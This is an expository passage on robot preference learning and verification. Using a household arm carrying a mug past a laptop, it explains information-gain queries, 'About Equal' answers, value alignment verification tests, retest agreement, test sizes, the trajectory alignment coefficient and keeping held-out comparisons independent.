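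Suppose that the robot asks a question about the mug only if the expected information gain is more than 0.1 bits. The expected gain from the first question is 0.61 bits, so the robot asks it. The answer makes one of the weights 92% probable, and the expected gain from a second question of the same kind is 0.20 bits, so the robot asks that too. If the second answer agrees with the first, the probability rises to about 99.3%. The expected gain from a third question is then only 0.02 bits, so the robot stops. If the second answer contradicts the first, the odds are even again and the expected gain from the next question returns to 0.61 bits.

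It is hard to say how many bits of information would justify interrupting someone's breakfast for a few seconds. Bıyık and colleagues set the cost of a question by trying out values on 100 simulated users, which doesn't show what the cost should be for a real one. They also considered costs that vary by question, such as a lower cost for pairs of behaviours that differ mainly in one feature and so may be easier to interpret.

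The robot's confidence when it stops also depends on its assumptions about the user. If it assumes a $\beta$ of 5 but the user's answers follow a $\beta$ of 1, it will report 99.3% confidence after two agreeing answers, when only 73% is justified. The robot can estimate $\beta$ along with the weights, but this takes more computation.

### When the user answers about something else

The mug user's true laptop weight is 0, which isn't one of the values the robot considers in this example. The two paths are equally good to this user, so they pick at random. The robot keeps asking until the user has chosen one path two more times than the other, which takes four questions on average. It then stops, having assigned a 99.3% probability to a preference the user doesn't have.

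Allowing a weight of 0 makes this mistake less likely. If 0, +1 and −1 start equally probable, two answers favouring the farther path raise +1 to only 77% and leave 0 at 23%. Raising +1 above 95% takes five agreeing answers.

A user's consistent answers can still mislead the robot if they depend on something it doesn't measure. Suppose that going around the laptop takes the arm across the user's newspaper. In the robot's features, the two paths still differ only in distance from the laptop, but the user picks the path near the laptop both times so they can keep reading. A robot choosing between +1 and −1 becomes 99.3% sure that they want hot coffee near the laptop, and asking the same question again will only make it more confident. Moving the newspaper, or swapping the two sides of the table, would distinguish the two explanations. A checker should therefore look at both how many questions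 the robot asked and whether they varied everything else the user could see.

### "I can't tell" as an answer

Many systems make the user choose one path or the other, which turns indifference into noise. Bıyık and colleagues also modelled a third answer, "About Equal". With $\delta$ for the smallest difference a person can perceive, the chance of choosing path A is

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,\delta - \beta(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

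and likewise for B. The chance of "About Equal" is $(e^{2\delta} - 1)\,P(A)\,P(B)$. When $\delta$ is 0, the third answer disappears and this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry rule.

With $\delta = 1$, a user whose laptop weight is +1 or −1 would answer "About Equal" to the laptop question about 15% of the time, compared with 46% for a user whose weight is 0. Each "About Equal" answer therefore triples the odds of 0 relative to either alternative. If all three weights start equally probable, two of these answers make 0 about 82% probable, so the robot has learned that the laptop probably doesn't matter.

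In simulations, allowing "About Equal" led to fewer wrong answers and faster learning, even when the robot had to work out $\delta$ for itself. But the researchers offered only the two paths in their tests with people, so there is less evidence about how real users would use the third option. Some might choose it just to finish sooner.

"I can't tell" could mean that the user sees no difference between the paths, sees one but doesn't mind it, or thinks each path has advantages that balance the other's. Bıyık and colleagues separately asked participants whether they could tell the options apart, and a household robot could do the same. If the user says no, the robot should show a more distinct pair without changing the weights.

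### Aiming questions at the doubtful feature

A robot that begins with a posterior from its user's demonstrations may be confidently wrong about whatever the user neglected to teach, and then has to use its first questions to correct the mistake. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues correct the starting point instead, using the variance test to identify the neglected features. The robot keeps what it has learned about well-taught features. For the doubtful ones, it flattens the prior so that every value of the weight is equally plausible. It keeps weights near zero for features that a language model judges irrelevant. Information gain then automatically favours questions about the doubtful features, because they account for most of the uncertainty.

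The robot can also tell the user which feature it is uncertain about and add "Please focus on this feature when comparing the two trajectories." It then interprets the answer as if the user had ignored every other feature.

Merker and colleagues tested the flattened prior in two simulated scenes, one with a robot arm carrying a utensil near a stove and the other with an arm carrying a cup of coffee near a laptop. A simulated user gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two features, then answered questions. The robot's chosen paths scored 13.0% better than with standard active learning after five questions, and 11.3% better after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in the stove scene, when the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at that person. Holding only the irrelevant features near zero helped less, so much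 of the benefit seems to come from discarding what the robot had wrongly inferred from the demonstrations.

Twelve people then answered questions in the coffee scene with the flattened prior, the sentence, both, or neither. Each person answered ten questions about each of two neglected features under all four conditions. The prior and the sentence each improved what the robot learned (p < .001 for both), and they helped more together than their separate effects would predict (p = .002). They were about equally helpful when used alone. The sentence also made the questions easier to answer and their purpose easier to understand.

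The researchers supplied the correct diagnosis in every condition, so nobody had to answer a question about the wrong feature. They also told participants to keep the mug upright, low, and away from the laptop and the person. Participants therefore already knew the right answer when the robot mentioned the laptop.

### How naming a feature can backfire

If a user attends only to the laptop, their answers can show whether they want the mug farther from it, but not how much extra height they would accept in exchange. In the simulations, when the demonstrations had neglected one feature, naming it improved performance for the first few questions, but performance then declined. The method limits the overall size of the weights, so as the answers raised the weight on the named feature, the other weights had to shrink, and no answer showed how large they should be.

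The simulations may overstate this problem for real users. In simulation, a robot that named the right feature but kept the uncorrected prior ended up worse than one that named nothing, but with real people it did significantly better after ten questions (p = .001). The simulated person could weigh every feature in every question unless told to focus, which is probably more than someone can manage while watching two clips. Real participants may also have kept paying some attention to the other features after the robot named one.

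Some participants felt constrained by the sentence naming a feature. One wasn't sure how much priority to give that feature over the others, and another liked deciding for themselves how to balance the features. Participants didn't clearly prefer any of the four conditions, and the sentence didn't significantly change whether they felt the questions covered what mattered. Merker and colleagues suggest drawing the user's attention to more features as the doubtful weight becomes clearer, but they haven't tested when to do so. For the mug, the robot could name the laptop in the first two or three questions, then drop the sentence and show pairs that trade distance from the laptop against height.

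A worse risk is that the user ignores the instruction. Suppose the robot asks about the laptop and shows a low path near it and a high path far from it. The mug user picks the low path because it is low. The robot assumes that height played no part in the answer, so it concludes that the user wants the mug near the laptop. Pairs that differ only in the named feature are safer until the robot has reason to trust that the user is following the instruction.

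### Asking about a rearranged table

Sometimes no pair of paths in the user's kitchen can distinguish between two sets of weights. In the earlier example, where lower paths also stayed farther from the laptop, the weights (0.6, 0, 1) and (0, 0.6, 1) predicted the same choices everywhere, so any comparison at that table gives 0 bits of information about which set is right. After the laptop moves, a choice between the low path beside it and the high path away from it gives about 0.59 bits.

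In *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), the robot looks for such rearrangements itself. It samples several very different sets of weights from its posterior, plans the best path under each, and looks for the most informative pair of paths. An outer search repeats this in imagined surroundings, for example with the objects on a table in new positions, and keeps the arrangement whose best pair would teach the robot the most.

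The researchers compared CRED with two other methods in a study of 25 people. One method showed random paths in random surroundings, and the other showed variations on the path the robot currently thought best, in fixed surroundings. Participants answered six questions per task with each method, choosing between paths drawn as arrows on a picture. The robot was supposed to avoid passing over electronics in the tabletop task and crossing asphalt roads in the navigation task. The table gives medians. A correlation of 1 means the robot's scores matched the assigned objective perfectly.

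| Method | Correlation, tabletop | Correlation, navigation | Ease of choosing (1–7) | Workload (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 | 6.0 | 1.83 |
| Random paths and surroundings | 0.75 | 0.57 | 4.5 | 2.67 |
| Variations on the current best path | 0.51 | 0.38 | 5.0 | 2.33 |

CRED's advantage in accuracy was significant except against random paths in the tabletop task. In simulated navigation, random paths in random surroundings had been competitive with CRED, but people found those paths harder to interpret. A question that is informative for a simulated user may therefore be much less informative for a real one.

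Six questions were enough for a good result on the table task, but Tung and colleagues had given people a simple rule to apply to a drawing. The mug user knows only that some motions feel wrong, and may not get that feeling from an arrow on a picture of a table they don't own. If the best imagined arrangement is practical, the user could set it up on the real table and watch the arm follow both paths.

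Showing the user behaviours in person isn't always safe. Merker and colleagues showed their pairs in simulation because a robot running arbitrary paths might hurt someone, and filtering out the dangerous paths would leave only acceptable behaviour to compare. Using cold water in the mug and a closed, unplugged laptop would make some mug comparisons safe to watch in person, but the user may not react to water as they do to hot coffee.

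### What answering is like for the user

Answering questions is physically easier than guiding a robot's arm. Merker and colleagues compared their participants with a separate group who had given demonstrations in the team's earlier study. On a scale from 0 to 100, physical demand averaged 3.8 for the questions and 31.7 for the demonstrations (p = .002). Overall workload was 17.4 for the questions and 24.2 for the demonstrations, but the difference wasn't significant and nearly vanished when physical demand was left out. Choosing between paths may therefore take about as much thought as demonstrating one. Naming the doubtful feature reduced overall workload from about 25 to about 17.

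People may also lose patience when they can't see the robot improving. Information gain selects paths that the robot rates as about equally good, because it can't predict which of them the user will prefer. Those paths may not be good, so the user may watch one mediocre motion after another while the robot's estimate becomes more accurate. Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving through Interaction*, designed a method to avoid this. Their robot generates many candidates around the behaviour it thinks the user likes, groups similar ones together and shows one from the middle of each group. The options differ from one another and get better as the user answers.

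Fourteen people used this method and two others to teach a robot arm how to hand them objects and a small tabletop robot how to gesture, ranking three behaviours at a time by their own taste. Of the three methods, they ranked the new one first on average and pure information gain last. They also felt that the robot adapted to them more with the new method (5.18 against 4.48 on a scale from 0 to 8, p = .009).

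In simulation, though, information gain learned the weights more accurately with four or eight features, but not with 16 or 32. The mug robot has only three features, so the questions that help it learn most accurately may well make it look as if it isn't learning. The interface in the study had a button that showed the robot's predicted best behaviour at any time. Similarly, a household robot could carry the mug along its current best path after every few questions.

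### Letting the user look around

A user who doesn't yet know what the robot can do may prefer browsing to answering questions. *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić, 2025) uses that browsing to learn which features people care about. Twenty-five people designed signals for a wheeled Kuri robot that helps find lost items. A signal might be a sound or head movement to show that the robot was searching. The researchers didn't tell participants what to prefer, and let them either choose among three options at a time or scroll through up to a hundred and try out any interesting ones on the robot.

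Trying an option this way took a person about 9 seconds, while answering a question took 27 seconds. The average participant tried about 73 options and answered 15 questions. The researchers then trained neural networks to describe each behaviour numerically, so that the descriptions of two behaviours a person had tried were closer to each other than to the description of one that person had ignored.

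To test these features, the researchers had 42 new people rank five behaviours at a time. For videos and sounds, combining these features with a standard method best predicted the choices kept out of training. For head movements, an untrained random network did just as well. When the robot used a simple weighted sum, as the mug robot does, features learned partly from browsing were best in 13 of 15 tests.

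The mug user could scroll through small drawings of possible paths and have the arm try a few. If the user keeps trying paths that differ in height and ignores those that differ near the laptop, height is probably worth asking about, and the user hasn't had to name it. But trying a path doesn't show that the user liked it. Participants often tried signals unrelated to the one they were designing, to see what the robot could do. People who already know a robot well may browse less, so this method would probably work best in the first few days.

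### Whether the question creates the preference

People sometimes construct a preference when asked for one, and a robot that chooses its questions well could make this more likely. It picks the feature it has learned least about, which the user may never have thought about, and shows them two paths that clearly differ in that feature. If it also says "please focus on the laptop", the user may just give the answer that seems sensible, as they may when asked for more demonstrations.

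Browsing avoids suggesting an answer, but users may still form their preferences as they browse. The studies by Merker and colleagues and by Tung and colleagues can't show how often this happens, because the researchers had told participants what to want. Forming a preference this way isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone who discovers while trying out paths that they like the robot to keep the mug low has learned something about themselves, and the robot should probably follow that preference if they still have it a month later.

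To check whether the wording of the question affects the choice, the robot can show a pair without comment first and repeat it later with the sentence about the laptop. If the user picks the farther path both times, the sentence probably didn't create the preference. If they pick it only after hearing the sentence, they may have made up an answer, or they may care about the laptop but not have been paying attention to it before. To help distinguish these cases, the robot can offer a path that stays farther from the laptop but takes ten seconds longer, without mentioning the laptop again. A user who worries about the laptop should accept some delay, while one who was only giving the sensible answer will probably choose the faster path.

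## Testing the learned preference on new comparisons

The mug robot may report 99% confidence in its weights when it stops asking questions. That figure depends on the robot's assumptions about the user, so a checker needs evidence the robot hasn't learned from. A held-out comparison is a preference query that the checker uses only to test the learned weights. The test is simple to run, but a robot with wrong weights can pass it unless the checker chooses the pairs well. Some of the user's answers will also be mistakes.

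### A driving test for robots

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, set out to design something like a driving test, a short set of questions that would show whether any given robot shares a person's values. They define passing by how the robot behaves. A robot is ε-aligned if, from every starting situation $s$,

$$V^*(s) - V^{\text{robot}}(s) \le \varepsilon$$

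Here $V^*(s)$ is the highest total score that any behaviour could achieve from that situation under the person's weights, and $V^{\text{robot}}(s)$ is the score that the robot's behaviour achieves under the same weights. Suppose the mug robot must choose between path A, which scores 1.12 for the user, and path B, which scores 1.38. If it takes A, it scores 0.26 less than it could have, so it is ε-aligned in that situation if ε is 0.3 but not if ε is 0.1. Exact alignment means ε is 0.

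Under this definition, a robot can have different weights from the user and still pass, as long as its weights lead to paths the user would rate as best. A robot whose weights are all zero doesn't pass. It rates every path equally, so its top-rated paths include the user's favourite but also ones that pour the coffee on the floor. Brown and colleagues therefore require that every path the robot might rate as best is also best for the user.

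A tester who assumes nothing about how the robot makes decisions can't prove exact alignment from any finite number of observed actions, because a robot acting at random could happen to do the right thing each time. Brown and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the robot is rational, meaning that it always does what its own weights score highest. The tester can then use the robot's answers to a few comparisons to work out how it would behave in other situations.

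### Each comparison rules out some weights

If the user prefers path A to path B, acceptable weights must give A the higher score:

$$w \cdot \big(\phi(A) - \phi(B)\big) > 0$$

The mug robot's three weights are a point in three-dimensional space, and this inequality cuts the space in two. All the weights consistent with the user's choice lie on one side, called a half-space. Each further comparison makes another cut, and the robot passes if its weights lie on the right side of every cut.

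Suppose a different user, who does care about the laptop, compares two paths that are equally low and equally level. One is 0.5 farther from the laptop on the feature's scale, and the user picks it. The difference in features is (0, 0.5, 0), so acceptable weights must make 0.5 × $w_2$ strictly greater than zero. The weights (0.5, −0.1, 0.8), which the robot learned from one clumsy push, give −0.05 and fail. The weights (0.5, 0, 1) give 0 and also fail, because a robot with those weights would score the paths as tied and might take either one.

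The table adds three more comparisons that this user might answer.

| How the path the user picked differs | Requirement | (0.5, −0.1, 0.8) | (0.5, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 farther from laptop | $0.5w_2 > 0$ | Fails | Tie |
| 0.5 closer to table | $0.5w_1 > 0$ | Passes | Passes |
| 0.4 closer to table and 0.3 farther from laptop | $0.4w_1 + 0.3w_2 > 0$ | Passes | Passes |
| 0.3 farther from laptop but 0.1 less close to table | $0.3w_2 - 0.1w_1 > 0$ | Fails | Fails |

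Two of these questions are redundant. If $w_1$ is positive and $0.3w_2$ is larger than $0.1w_1$, then $w_2$ is also positive, so any robot that meets the second and fourth requirements meets the others. Brown and colleagues find redundant questions by removing one at a time and using linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to check whether any weights meet the remaining requirements but violate the removed one. If none do, they leave the question out. In a small grid world where a robot had to reach a goal on an island without entering the water, two comparisons were enough to test any rational robot.

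They also drop pairs whose two paths are almost equally good. A robot that is within ε of the best behaviour may rank such a pair wrongly without doing real harm, so including the pair would fail robots that ought to pass. For example, the original mug user has a laptop weight of 0 and so chooses between the two laptop paths at random. A test that included this pair would fail a robot with a small laptop weight about half the time, whether that weight was positive or negative.

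The tester needs an estimate of the user's weights to find out which pairs are close. If the estimate is (0.5, 0.1, 1), the laptop pair differs by only 0.05, and a tester who has set ε at 0.1 will drop it. This is right if the estimate is accurate, but if the user cares a lot about the laptop and the earlier questions failed to reveal it, the tester has removed the question that would have exposed the error.

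### When neither side can state its values

The proofs are simplest when the person can write down their weights. A household user with a tacit preference can't, and a robot controlled by a neural network may not have a list of weights to read either. For this case Brown and colleagues build the test from choices alone:

1. Ask the person to compare pairs of trajectories, using an existing method for choosing informative questions, and estimate their weights from the answers.
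2. Remove duplicate questions.
3. Drop pairs whose estimated difference in score is below ε.
4. Remove redundant questions, then ask the robot to choose within each remaining pair. It passes if it matches the person every time.

The researchers tried this in a driving simulator with a simulated person whose preference weights they knew. They counted a robot as aligned if it agreed with those weights on every sufficiently distinct pair from a pool of more than 1,000. The best tests classified robots with 100% accuracy, and one of them needed only six of the 100 questions the simulated person had answered. Collecting more than 50 answers helped little. The result shows that a few questions can replace many of the same kind, as long as the answers are reliable.

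In a pilot where the authors answered the questions themselves, the best accuracy was 72%. Guessing would have scored about 50%, since they had aimed for roughly equal numbers of aligned and misaligned robots. They labeled each set of weights as aligned or misaligned by judging whether one trajectory planned from it looked reasonable. They call this procedure "unjustified" because it ignores situations that a sensible robot rarely gets into. The 72% also comes from the best value of ε they tried, which tends to overstate accuracy. It is therefore a rough early figure, and we can't tell how much of the shortfall came from the test and how much from the labels used to score it.

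This kind of test can also be too strict. Many questions that are useful for learning compare two mediocre paths, and a robot that would never take either can fail for ranking them wrongly. When Brown and colleagues generated extra questions at random and answered them using the estimated weights, almost no robot passed.

### Certifying every environment with two

A robot that passes a test at one table may still misbehave at another. Brown and colleagues prove that, in principle, a tester can verify ε-alignment across an unlimited number of environments by examining the robot's choices in two. The environments may differ in what the robot can do and what its actions cause, but they must have the same possible situations and the same scores for them.

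In almost every situation in both test environments, the robot can either stay there for good or take a gamble that leads to the best possible situation with some probability and otherwise to the worst. Suppose the person's scores run from 0 for the worst situation to 1 for the best, and a mug 20 cm from the laptop scores 0.7. In the first environment, the gamble has a 65% chance of reaching the best situation, so a robot with the person's values should stay where it is. In the second, the chance is 75%, so it should gamble. A robot that makes both choices must value that situation between 0.65 and 0.75. If it chooses correctly in every situation, its scores are close enough to the person's that the errors can't add up to more than ε over a whole task.

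The theorem assumes a tester who knows the person's exact score for every situation, which a user with a tacit preference can't provide. The tester must also be able to decide where every action leads, and no one can build a kitchen in which moving a mug has a 65% chance of producing the best possible outcome. Each of the two questions asks for the robot's choice in every situation, so the test might involve thousands of choices. The theorem also requires the robot to be perfectly rational. For the mug, the theorem mainly suggests that finding out what the user wants is most of the difficulty, because testing is quick once somebody knows.

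### How often the user's answers are right

A test that requires a perfect match leaves no room for the user's mistakes. To allow for them, the checker can measure retest agreement, which is how often a person gives the same answer when they see the same comparison again. With independent mistakes, the retest agreement $a$ is again $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the chance that each answer is right. Solving for $p$ gives

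$$p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}$$

With 85% retest agreement, $p$ is about 0.92, so a robot with exactly the user's weights would match about 92% of their answers. If a six-question test required a perfect score, that robot would pass only 60% of the time.

Agreement of 85% is plausible for videos of a robot arm. *FARPLS* (2024) tested a system for collecting preferences on 42 people, who each compared 115 pairs of clips of an arm moving a can between tables. Ten of the pairs were repeats. People who saw only the two clips side by side gave the same answer to a repeated pair 79% of the time. Agreement was 89% for people whose screen also marked key moments, such as collisions, and showed how unusual each clip was. That group also saw pairs in a more helpful order and got messages about their consistency, so the markers may not explain the whole difference. The two groups didn't differ significantly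 in how confident they felt, so a user's confidence is a poor substitute for repeating some questions.

People may be more consistent when they give scores. In *A Graph Neural Network to Model Disruption in Human-Aware Robot Navigation* (2021), four people each scored 200 samples of robot navigation twice. Each person's two sets of scores showed "almost perfect" agreement on the standard scale for one question, and generally lower agreement for another.

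In *RobotEQ 3.0*, Zhang, Che and colleagues (2026) had ten people choose what they would want a robot to do in 1,800 scenes, and repeated 20 of the scenes without telling them. When averaging results across people, they gave more weight to those whose answers were more stable. They also point out that two people who disagree may want different things, so only a person's disagreement with their own earlier answers is a sign of error. Someone checking a household robot can also repeat comparisons without telling the user, but can't give an inconsistent user less weight, because only that user's preference matters.

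Twenty repeats give only a rough estimate. If the mug user gives the same answer on 17 of 20, the observed agreement is 85%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 95%.

The calculation also assumes that every pair is equally hard. Suppose instead that the user is certain about 70% of the pairs and chooses at random on the rest. Retest agreement is again 85%, because half of the random choices match by chance, but a perfect robot would now match only 85% of the answers. With retest agreement of 85%, the best achievable score is therefore between 85% and 92%.

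A bigger problem is that a retest cannot detect consistent misjudgement. If a flat video makes a path in front of the laptop seem to pass over the laptop, the user may reject that path every time. Their retest agreement could be 100% even though all their answers about that path are wrong. A user who remembers their earlier answers will also look more reliable than they are.

### How many questions a test needs

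Consider again the user who wants the mug kept away from the laptop, and a robot that has this preference backwards but is otherwise right. Suppose the laptop decides the answer in 20% of randomly chosen pairs. On the other 80%, the robot matches the user's answers 92% of the time, like a perfect robot. On the laptop pairs, it matches only when the user makes a mistake, which is 8% of the time. Its overall score is

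$$0.8 \times 0.92 + 0.2 \times 0.08 \approx 0.75$$

The checker therefore has to distinguish a robot that scores 92% on average from one that scores 75%. A standard approximation gives the number of questions needed to keep the risk of error at 5% each way:

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645\left(\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)} + \sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}\right)}{p_1 - p_2}\right)^2$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two expected scores, and 1.645 corresponds to a 5% risk. The result is about 50 questions. With that many and a pass mark of 43, the perfect robot fails 4.8% of the time and the reversed robot passes 4.7% of the time. People in the *FARPLS* study who saw only the clips took about 12 seconds per pair, so this test would take about ten minutes on video, and much longer with a real arm.

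If the user is less consistent, the test has to be longer:

| Retest agreement | Chance each answer is right | Random questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 69% | 81% | about 130 |
| 79% | 88% | about 70 |
| 85% | 92% | about 50 |
| 89% | 94% | about 40 |

A rarer error also makes the test longer. If the laptop were decisive in only 5% of random pairs, checking with the 85% user would take about 560 questions.

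Asking only about distance from the laptop is far more efficient. The checker picks three different pairs, each with two options that differ only in that distance, and passes the robot if it matches the user on at least two. A perfect robot passes about 98% of the time, and the reversed robot about 2%. One question wouldn't be enough, because the user's answer would be wrong 8% of the time.

But the aimed test catches only the error someone thought of. A robot that is right about the laptop but wrong about how level to keep the mug would pass all three questions. Fifty random pairs would have some chance of exposing the error, and the mismatches might show what it was. A sensible plan is to aim a few questions at each feature the audit flagged as doubtful and use random pairs for the rest. The checker should also record which questions are aimed and which are random before seeing any answers,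 since it is easy to find a pattern in six or seven mismatches afterwards.

Three questions are also too few to show that a user is indifferent. The original mug user, whose laptop weight is 0, would by chance give three answers in the same direction a quarter of the time, but six in the same direction only 3% of the time.

### Scoring partial agreement

A pass mark doesn't show how far off a failing robot is. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a score for this called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. It compares a person's ranking of trajectories with the ranking that a reward function produces:

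$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function rank the same way, and $Q$ is the number they rank in opposite ways. $X_0$ is the number of pairs that only the reward function rates as equal, and $Y_0$ is the number that only the person rates as equal. The result runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

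Suppose the user prefers one path in each of ten pairs, and the robot agrees on eight. If it reverses the two laptop pairs, the coefficient is (8 − 2)/10, or 0.6. If it rates the paths in those two pairs as equal, the coefficient is 8 divided by the square root of 10 × 8, or about 0.89. A robot that prefers the mug near the laptop therefore scores lower than one that ignores the laptop, which seems right.

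Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient on 11 people experienced in reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error to maximise a reward. In a simple game about finding food and water, participants saw an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories and picked which of two reward functions better fitted the expert's preferences. Without the coefficient, they picked the function that trained the better agent 65% of the time. This rose to 93% with the coefficient, and to 95% when they also saw a chart of where the two rankings differed. Even specialists found it hard to tell from a reward function alone what an agent would do. Twelve trajectories were enough because the researchers had chosen them to show varied behaviour, and scores based on them closely tracked scores based on 1,200.

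However, the researchers generated the "expert" ranking with a formula based on the game's own measure of success, so it contained no mistakes or tacit preferences. The study shows that the coefficient is a useful summary when the ranking is right. The researchers warn that the coefficient could mislead people if the stated preferences aren't what the person really wants.

### Keeping the test separate from learning

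A comparison stops being held out once anyone uses the answer to improve the robot, and this can happen gradually. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), one author judged 148 pairs of video clips of a simulated lunar lander, and another 11 practitioners tuned eight reward weights to match those preferences. Agents trained on the final weights landed on the pad 63% of the time when the practitioners could see the coefficient, and 20% when they couldn't. The groups had only six and five people, so the size of that gap is very uncertain. Practitioners who could see the coefficient adjusted their weights an average of 44 times. After that many attempts, a high coefficient partly reflects how well they had fitted those particular answers, so the landing rate is better evidence. The researchers then trained reward models to maximise a version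 of the coefficient directly, which makes fresh comparisons even more necessary.

Choosing the best of many candidates has a similar effect. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) had a language model write many reward functions for a racing game and kept those that agreed best with earlier preferences, which came from another AI model. This saved a lot of computing, and they then trained and compared the ones they kept. But a high score used to select a candidate shouldn't also count as its final check. If 20 flawed mug robots each had a 4.7% chance of passing the 50-question test, and their results were independent, there would be a 62% chance that at least one passed.

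In *RobotEQ 3.0*, Zhang and colleagues gave AI models a profile of each person and asked them to predict that person's choices. One model's score rose from 65.6 to 74.8 out of 100. But the higher figure uses whichever of ten versions of each person's profile worked best on the same scenes used for scoring, so part of the gain is probably luck.

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 ways to verify robot behaviour, suggests measuring the fraction of an apparent improvement that carries over to judges the robot never trained against. The same fraction can be calculated for held-out comparisons. Suppose the mug robot's agreement with the answers it learned from rises from 60% to 95% over a month, while its agreement with held-out answers rises from 60% to 67%. The first gain is 35 points and the second is 7, so only a fifth of the improvement carried over to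 new comparisons.

### The circularity problem

Even comparisons that weren't used in training aren't fully independent evidence. If the same user answers them, and the checker builds them from the same features used in training, the test will miss the same things the training missed.

The robot that mistook a user's wish to keep reading their newspaper for a wish to have hot coffee near the laptop can still pass every calculation above. If the checker sets aside new pairs at the same table with the newspaper in the same place, the user will keep choosing the path near the laptop, and the robot will predict those choices about 92% of the time.

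Missing features cause the same problem, because the checker varies only what the robot can represent. If the arm's speed bothers the user but the robot doesn't represent speed, no pair of paths will reveal this unless the two happen to differ in speed. Brown and colleagues say their biggest assumption is that the reward is a weighted sum of features that the person and the robot share. They suggest that methods for detecting missing features could make this assumption more realistic, though those methods can miss features too.

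Asking more questions doesn't fix these problems, because it only reduces the effect of random mistakes. A checker who asks 500 questions at the same table will get a very precise result but will still be measuring the wrong thing.

### Getting more independent evidence

One remedy is to test the learned preference on a different display from the one used for teaching. If the user taught the robot by comparing clips on a phone, the checker can show the test pairs in virtual reality or on the real arm. An error caused by the flat picture will then appear as a mismatch between the user's choices and the learned preference. The checker should first repeat some pairs within each display to tell the user's ordinary inconsistency apart from an effect of the display.

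Physical trials test more than clips do because the user reacts to everything the robot does, including things it has no feature for. They hear the motor, feel the arm pass close by and wait for the coffee. The checker should also move the objects, including the newspaper, between trials. Physical trials are slow, so a user might do ten in a week but could judge 50 clips in one sitting. Ten trials aimed at the doubtful features are probably more useful than those 50 clips.

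Human comparison of whole behaviours is well regarded in robotics. In their survey, Wan and colleagues rate human judgements as the closest available measure of what a task is really for, but note that they are expensive, sparse and sometimes inconsistent. Their example of direct comparison is RoboArena, which ranks robot control systems through double-blind trials, in which the judges don't know which system they are watching. It has collected more than 600 paired episodes. Wan and colleagues also criticise researchers for nearly always using a person as the reference but seldom reporting that person's error rate. They ask researchers to report the agreement between two human judges, which makes sense for deciding whether a drawer is open. For a personal preference, a better measure is retest agreement, which is how often the same person gives the same answer when asked again.

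A household checker could run a small version of such a trial by building a rival to the robot's model. If the robot's model has the weights (0.6, 0, 1), the rival could have (0, 0.6, 1). The checker moves the laptop next to the low path so that the two models choose different paths. The arm then carries out both paths in random order, and the user picks one without knowing which model produced it. The original mug user would choose the low path about 92% of the time, so the better model would win a best-of-three about 98% of the time. If the two paths are closer in value and the user picks the better one only 79% of the time, the checker would need a best-of-seven for the better model to win more than 95% of the time.

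The random order matters because people may favour whichever option they see last, as the shoppers comparing identical stockings seem to have done. It also helps to compare the learned behaviour with the robot's factory settings. If the user doesn't prefer the learned behaviour, the month of nudging has achieved little, even if the weights predict their answers well.

Two models built from the same three features can share a fault. If neither has a feature for speed, both may produce paths that cross the table too slowly, and the user will pick the less annoying one. The checker should therefore let the user reject both paths and count how often they do. A model is still missing something if it beats its rival in trials where the user would have preferred neither path.

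## Showing the user what the robot has concluded

In a blind trial, the user picks a path without knowing which model produced it. The checker can instead have the robot present its conclusion to the user, then ask whether it is right. This is quicker than fifty comparisons and lets the user object to something nobody thought to test. But the user may agree out of politeness, or because the conclusion sounds sensible.

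### What a "yes" is worth

Approval is only evidence if the user would have been less likely to approve a wrong conclusion. Bayes' rule shows how much it is worth:

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{yes}) = \frac{c\,a}{c\,a + (1-c)\,f}$$

Here $c$ is the probability, before the user is asked, that the conclusion is right, $a$ is the chance that the user approves a right conclusion, and $f$ is the chance that they approve a wrong one. Suppose $c$ is 50% and $a$ is 95%. If the user approves wrong conclusions 20% of the time, a "yes" raises the probability that the conclusion is right to 83%. If they approve wrong ones 90% of the time, it rises to only 51%.

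A robot that simply asks "was that right?" may well get a high $f$. In *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes in a Learning from Demonstration* (2016), a robot performed a dance and asked whether it had done it correctly. People who had smiled and nodded along typically said yes, but so did one participant whose behavior led the researchers to expect a no. This is only one case, but a household user who wants to get on with breakfast also has a reason to say yes.

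### Acting out the preference

The robot can show the user what it has concluded by doing the task. This suits a preference the user cannot put into words, because they only have to notice whether the motion feels wrong, as they did when they first nudged the arm.

Many trips reveal little about the robot's weights, though. A viewer learns from a demonstration by comparing the robot's path with others it could have taken. Each path it chooses rules out some weights, just as each answer to a comparison does. Suppose the laptop sits beside the low path, and the robot takes that path, with feature values (0.9, 0.1, 1), over a higher one farther from the laptop, with values (0.1, 0.9, 1). Its weights must satisfy $0.8w_1 - 0.8w_2 \ge 0$, so it must give closeness to the table at least as much weight as distance from the laptop. If the low path were also the one farther from the laptop, a robot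 that cares only about the laptop would make the same trip, and the user's approval couldn't distinguish between the two sets of weights.

The viewer also has to think of what the robot could have done instead. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) chooses demonstrations by considering what else a viewer might expect the robot to do. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) added tests of the viewer's understanding and used the answers to choose further demonstrations, which reduced the regret in people's test answers by 43% compared with a baseline. Both studies measured whether people understood the robot, not whether they agreed with it, but agreement means little until the user understands the robot. The checker can test this before the arm moves by asking the user to trace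 the route they expect the mug to take. If they trace the wrong one, they don't yet understand what they are being asked to approve.

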